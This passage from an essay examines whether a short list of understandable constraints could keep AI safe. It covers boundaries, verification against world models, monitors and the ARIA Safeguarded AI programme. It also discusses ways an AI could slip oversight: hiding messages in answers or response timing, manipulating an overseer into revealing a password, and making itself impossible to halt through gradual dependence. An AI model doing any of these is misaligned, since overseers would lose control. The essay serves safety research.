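where the prime again marks the situation one step later. In words, if we already know the state of the inside and the boundary, knowing about the outside doesn't help us predict what happens inside next. A person's boundary is roughly the skin and the senses. A stabbing breaks the equation, because what happens to the organs next depends on where the knife is. For the hospital's database, the boundary might be the software through which the clinics read and write records. Someone who edits the disk directly has bypassed it.

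This definition is attractive because it contains no ethics. It applies to a cell, a person or a company, and Dalrymple hoped that an AI with very different concepts from ours would still recognise it.

In August 2022 he sketched how a "night watchman" AI, which would protect everyone's basic security and do nothing else, might score the world. Let b be minus the extent to which others have violated a citizen's boundary, and r minus the extent to which the citizen falls short of a baseline share of natural resources. The score is

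U = min over all citizens of min(b, r)

so U is 0 only if nobody's boundary has been violated and nobody lacks the baseline resources. "U = 0" works well as an invariant. As a measure of how bad things are, it is crude, because once one citizen has suffered a severe violation, milder violations of a million others don't change the score.

### Cancer, violence and infection

Dalrymple argued that boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary. An AI that set out to cure cancer would therefore have to cross the boundary itself.

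The contrast shows that he didn't mean the list to cover everything good. But it also reveals a difficulty. He wanted a property Q that lies strictly between two others:

everything humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not killing everyone

The second arrow is the sufficiency claim. The first arrow means that an ideal world would satisfy Q. An ideal world would presumably include cancer surgery, which crosses the boundary of the patient's body. A ban on crossing boundaries therefore needs an exception for patients who consent, and someone has to define consent.

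The pandemic example is also incomplete, because a virus enters the lungs with the air, through an opening that the boundary is supposed to have. The Markov blanket specifies where influences may enter, but not which ones. Somebody has to add that air may pass and a dangerous virus may not, using knowledge of what harms people.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is even harder to rule out, because an AI that talks an overseer into revealing a password acts through the overseer's senses, so the equation for the Markov blanket still holds. Counting every influence through the senses as a violation would prevent this manipulation, but it would also stop the AI from warning anyone about a fire. Whether an argument is honest or manipulative depends on things like whether the speaker is exploiting a weakness in the listener's reasoning, and the definition of a boundary doesn't cover those.

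Nora Ammann, who now directs Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, proposed a way to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI works in isolation and must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give that answer or withhold it, so it controls at most one bit of what people learn.

In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple explained how a task might be specified so that it has only one answer. Engineers who want a face mask would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, and add perhaps 50 tiebreakers they don't care about, such as the smoothest possible shape. He estimated that tasks of this kind produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

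This is a good example of replacing a predicate that nobody can state with a stricter one that people can check, but it has limits. A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the time an AI takes to answer can also carry information. The commenter suggested limiting the total number of bits people receive, but admitted that nobody knows a safe number. Dalrymple himself estimates that most of the economy consists of tasks the method can't handle.

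### Losing control by consent

Suppose the hospital's managers like the planner so much that they let it run the pharmacy, then the rota, then the building. They give informed consent each time. After ten years, none of the staff can do these jobs. The planner has crossed no boundary, and everyone has plenty of resources, so U is still 0. But the overseers can no longer halt the planner safely, because the hospital would stop working.

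The same could happen to a whole society. If AI systems ran everything and then stopped maintaining it, many people would die even though no one had broken into anything. A defender of boundaries could answer that the AI had promised to keep things running, and that breaking a promise people rely on violates their boundaries. This would make stopping a violation, but by then people would already depend on the AI. The answer also wouldn't apply if the AI kept its promise forever but people lost the power to change course.

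An invariant about ability, such as "overseers can still halt the system", works better here. If halting must leave the hospital working, this invariant would become false as soon as the last pharmacist who could take over left. A list of only boundaries would therefore be too short, and adding the ability to halt would close at least this gap.

Whether a short list of constraints is sufficient depends on what "existential safety" means. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview report that Dalrymple now regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as inevitable and not necessarily bad. Many people would call the same outcome a catastrophe. Dalrymple and these people could agree on every feature in the list and still disagree about whether the list is sufficient.

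### What the 2024 paper offers

The features have to be defined in terms of a world model, and someone has to check that a plan keeps them near 0. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the list of features would be the *safety specification*, and a *verifier* would prove that an AI's output meets it according to the world model, or bound the probability that it does.

The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules are at level 3 if they cover limited properties and level 6 if they cover comprehensive safety. The list proposed in the hypothesis would be near level 6, or at level 5 if AI systems drafted its parts and people audited them.

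On how to get there, the paper offers methods rather than a finished list. Its remedies for vague words like "harm", and for proxies that fail under optimisation, include these:

- Write conservative predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One candidate is that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world.
- Specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can state what it means for a car to drive safely even though they can't state what it means for its vision software to classify every object correctly.
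- Have AI systems look for cases in which two candidate specifications differ, much as Acar and Goldweber later did with security rules.

The specifications the paper describes as easy are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, or a chip with a remote off-switch. Each covers one device and one danger. The hypothesis is that enough of them would add up to existential safety, but the paper doesn't settle whether this is true.

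Small errors in the model also add up over a long plan, as small risks do with confidence thresholds. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1 percent at each step, the paper's formula guarantees only a 37 percent chance that a 1,000-step plan proven to meet its specification will meet it in reality.

### Dickson: nobody can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann's reply quotes at length, objects that a proof can only cover a simplified model of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed. A faulty transistor could still have ruined it. Dickson expects the same limit to apply to the most serious AI threats, because they involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model accurately or measure in enough detail.

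Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and if that is always true, engineers can build a proof on it. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. It doesn't require complete data about the starting state. Engineers can also add monitors like those of Mitsch and Platzer, in case events depart from the model.

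Ammann's most ambitious example is a test for dangerous viruses. She suggests checking each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in, instead of simulating a whole human body, as Dickson assumes the test would require. If no pair would, the virus can't infect a person. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

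This is a fair answer to the claim that useful predictions need exact models. The example also shows that a property can be proven without being enough to ensure safety. A virus that can't enter a human cell could still do harm by destroying wheat.

An overapproximation can also be too loose to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. Suppose the hospital's model allows the contractor to do anything after receiving an email. Some of those actions are disastrous, so the guard must block every email. If the model allows only what a sensible contractor would do, the plan can go ahead, but the guarantee depends on a domain assumption about the contractor. A commenter on Ammann's post, evidently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind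 could be tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration.

A guarantee is relative to a model, and the monitor checks that model, so the same comment's argument that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is weak.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, the world it operates in must be one that can be modeled accurately. This may well be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in a form that people can't read. The hypothesis requires features that people understand, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge shows how hard it may be to translate the AI's model into such features.

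Most of Dickson's argument is about proof. One can accept all of it and still think that people could write down the right list. If they did, overseers could use it to decide what to measure and when to stop, even without a guarantee.

### Hatfield-Dodds: the difficulty has only moved

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, points out a gap at each step from the properties people want, to the specification that describes what a system does, to the implementation that does it, to reality. In his view, proving that an AI is safe according to a world model and a specification only moves the difficulty into the model and the specification. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

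This objection is more relevant to stating invariants than Dickson's. Ammann makes several replies:

- The specification doesn't have to define safety in general. It can list the states that one particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line.
- The advanced controller doesn't have to be safe by itself. In a design called *black-box simplex*, the verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over.
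- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and about what people want. This one writes them down, so that others can inspect them.

The second reply is the most useful for overseers, because "the backup can still recover" is often easier to state than "nothing bad will happen". But like the similar invariant about halting, it still requires somebody to specify which states count as safe and supply a backup that reaches them. Electricity networks have both, but nobody has described either for a society being swayed by a very persuasive AI.

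Ammann partly agrees. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, but she thinks it is better suited to power grids and supply chains.

The dispute about DNA synthesis machines ended similarly. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who had co-written the proposal, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he had never meant that. He had meant that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. "The sequence is on the list" is an excellent predicate because experts have already made the difficult judgement. Omohundro's reply therefore supports Hatfield-Dodds's account of where the difficulty goes, but also shows that moving it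 can be worthwhile.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple founded the programme to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled a phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary frontier models to have the necessary skills soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges an early international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by producing tools for formal modelling and proof, and is due to end in late 2027.

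ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, said in July that the theory for large world models was on schedule but there was nothing to try yet.

So the programme isn't currently testing the hypothesis. Security software is a sensible place to start, but the desired property is unusually easy to state there. The thesis does discuss specifications for the wider world, such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This comparison uses the inaction baseline, which has well-known problems.

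On the main point, Ammann has moved close to Hatfield-Dodds. She writes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit. One part of the programme studies how to help people do that, and another studies how those affected should decide which risks are acceptable. Dalrymple similarly told his interviewer that safety cases are possible where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. That condition is close to the "understandable" part of his hypothesis, and he now treats it as holding in narrow applications.

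He now places more hope in AI systems that recognise what is good without a list. In a 2026 *Dialogue* with him, Gabriel Alfour argued that neither people nor language models have yet discovered a general concept of the good, and that our morals fail badly outside familiar situations. If Alfour is right, we still need narrow constraints, but it will be hard to tell whether we have chosen the right ones.

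### Constraints that might be unsafe

The critics above doubt that people can write or verify a good list, but D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that even attractive rules against causing harm could make an AI dangerous. He agrees with Dalrymple that safety and morality are separate goals, and would put safety first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction.

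He first considers adding absolute prohibitions to whatever else guides an AI. A ban on every risk of serious harm would stop the AI from acting, much as a strict knowledge rule can stop a plan. Banning only risks above a threshold would let it act, but would give no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold. An AI that must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction needs a way to rank the first as better.

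Dalrymple's features partly avoid this problem because they come in degrees, so a feature that counted deaths would rank the two options correctly. With several features, someone would have to decide how to weigh violations of one against violations of another. The hospital's guard avoids this choice by halting, as long as halting is safe.

D'Alessandro's main target is *deontology*, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. Many deontologists think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. An argument by Mogensen and MacAskill shows where this might lead:

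1. Many everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which people are born.
2. Those people and their descendants will suffer harms that the action helped to cause.
3. They will also enjoy benefits, but probably not vastly greater ones.
4. So the action is forbidden.

An AI that accepted this might do nothing. But some deontologists also hold that we must prevent our own future wrongs, even by committing a smaller one now. An AI that shared this view, and expected people to use it to help create 10²³ new beings, might conclude that it should first disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive.

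D'Alessandro doesn't endorse the argument about everyday actions, and thinks another philosopher has answered it. He claims only that many ways of building a moral AI, including some that look safe, carry risks of this kind. That is enough to show that a clear, popular rule against harm can be insufficient for survival.

An invariant avoids the worst of this because it doesn't trade violations now against violations later. A step that kills someone fails the check, no matter what it would prevent. The night watchman's score is more vulnerable if an AI tries to maximise it, because it covers violations by anyone. A world with no citizens contains no violations, and an AI might bring about such a world without crossing any boundary, by persuading everyone not to have children.

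Using the list only to check one AI's steps would therefore be safer, but it would not constrain other AIs, and the hypothesis is that the list would ensure safety from existential catastrophe, whoever causes it. This is why Dalrymple wanted a watchman that acts. To be sufficient in his sense, the list must either constrain every dangerous AI, which he no longer expects governments to arrange, or direct at least one of them to stop the rest.
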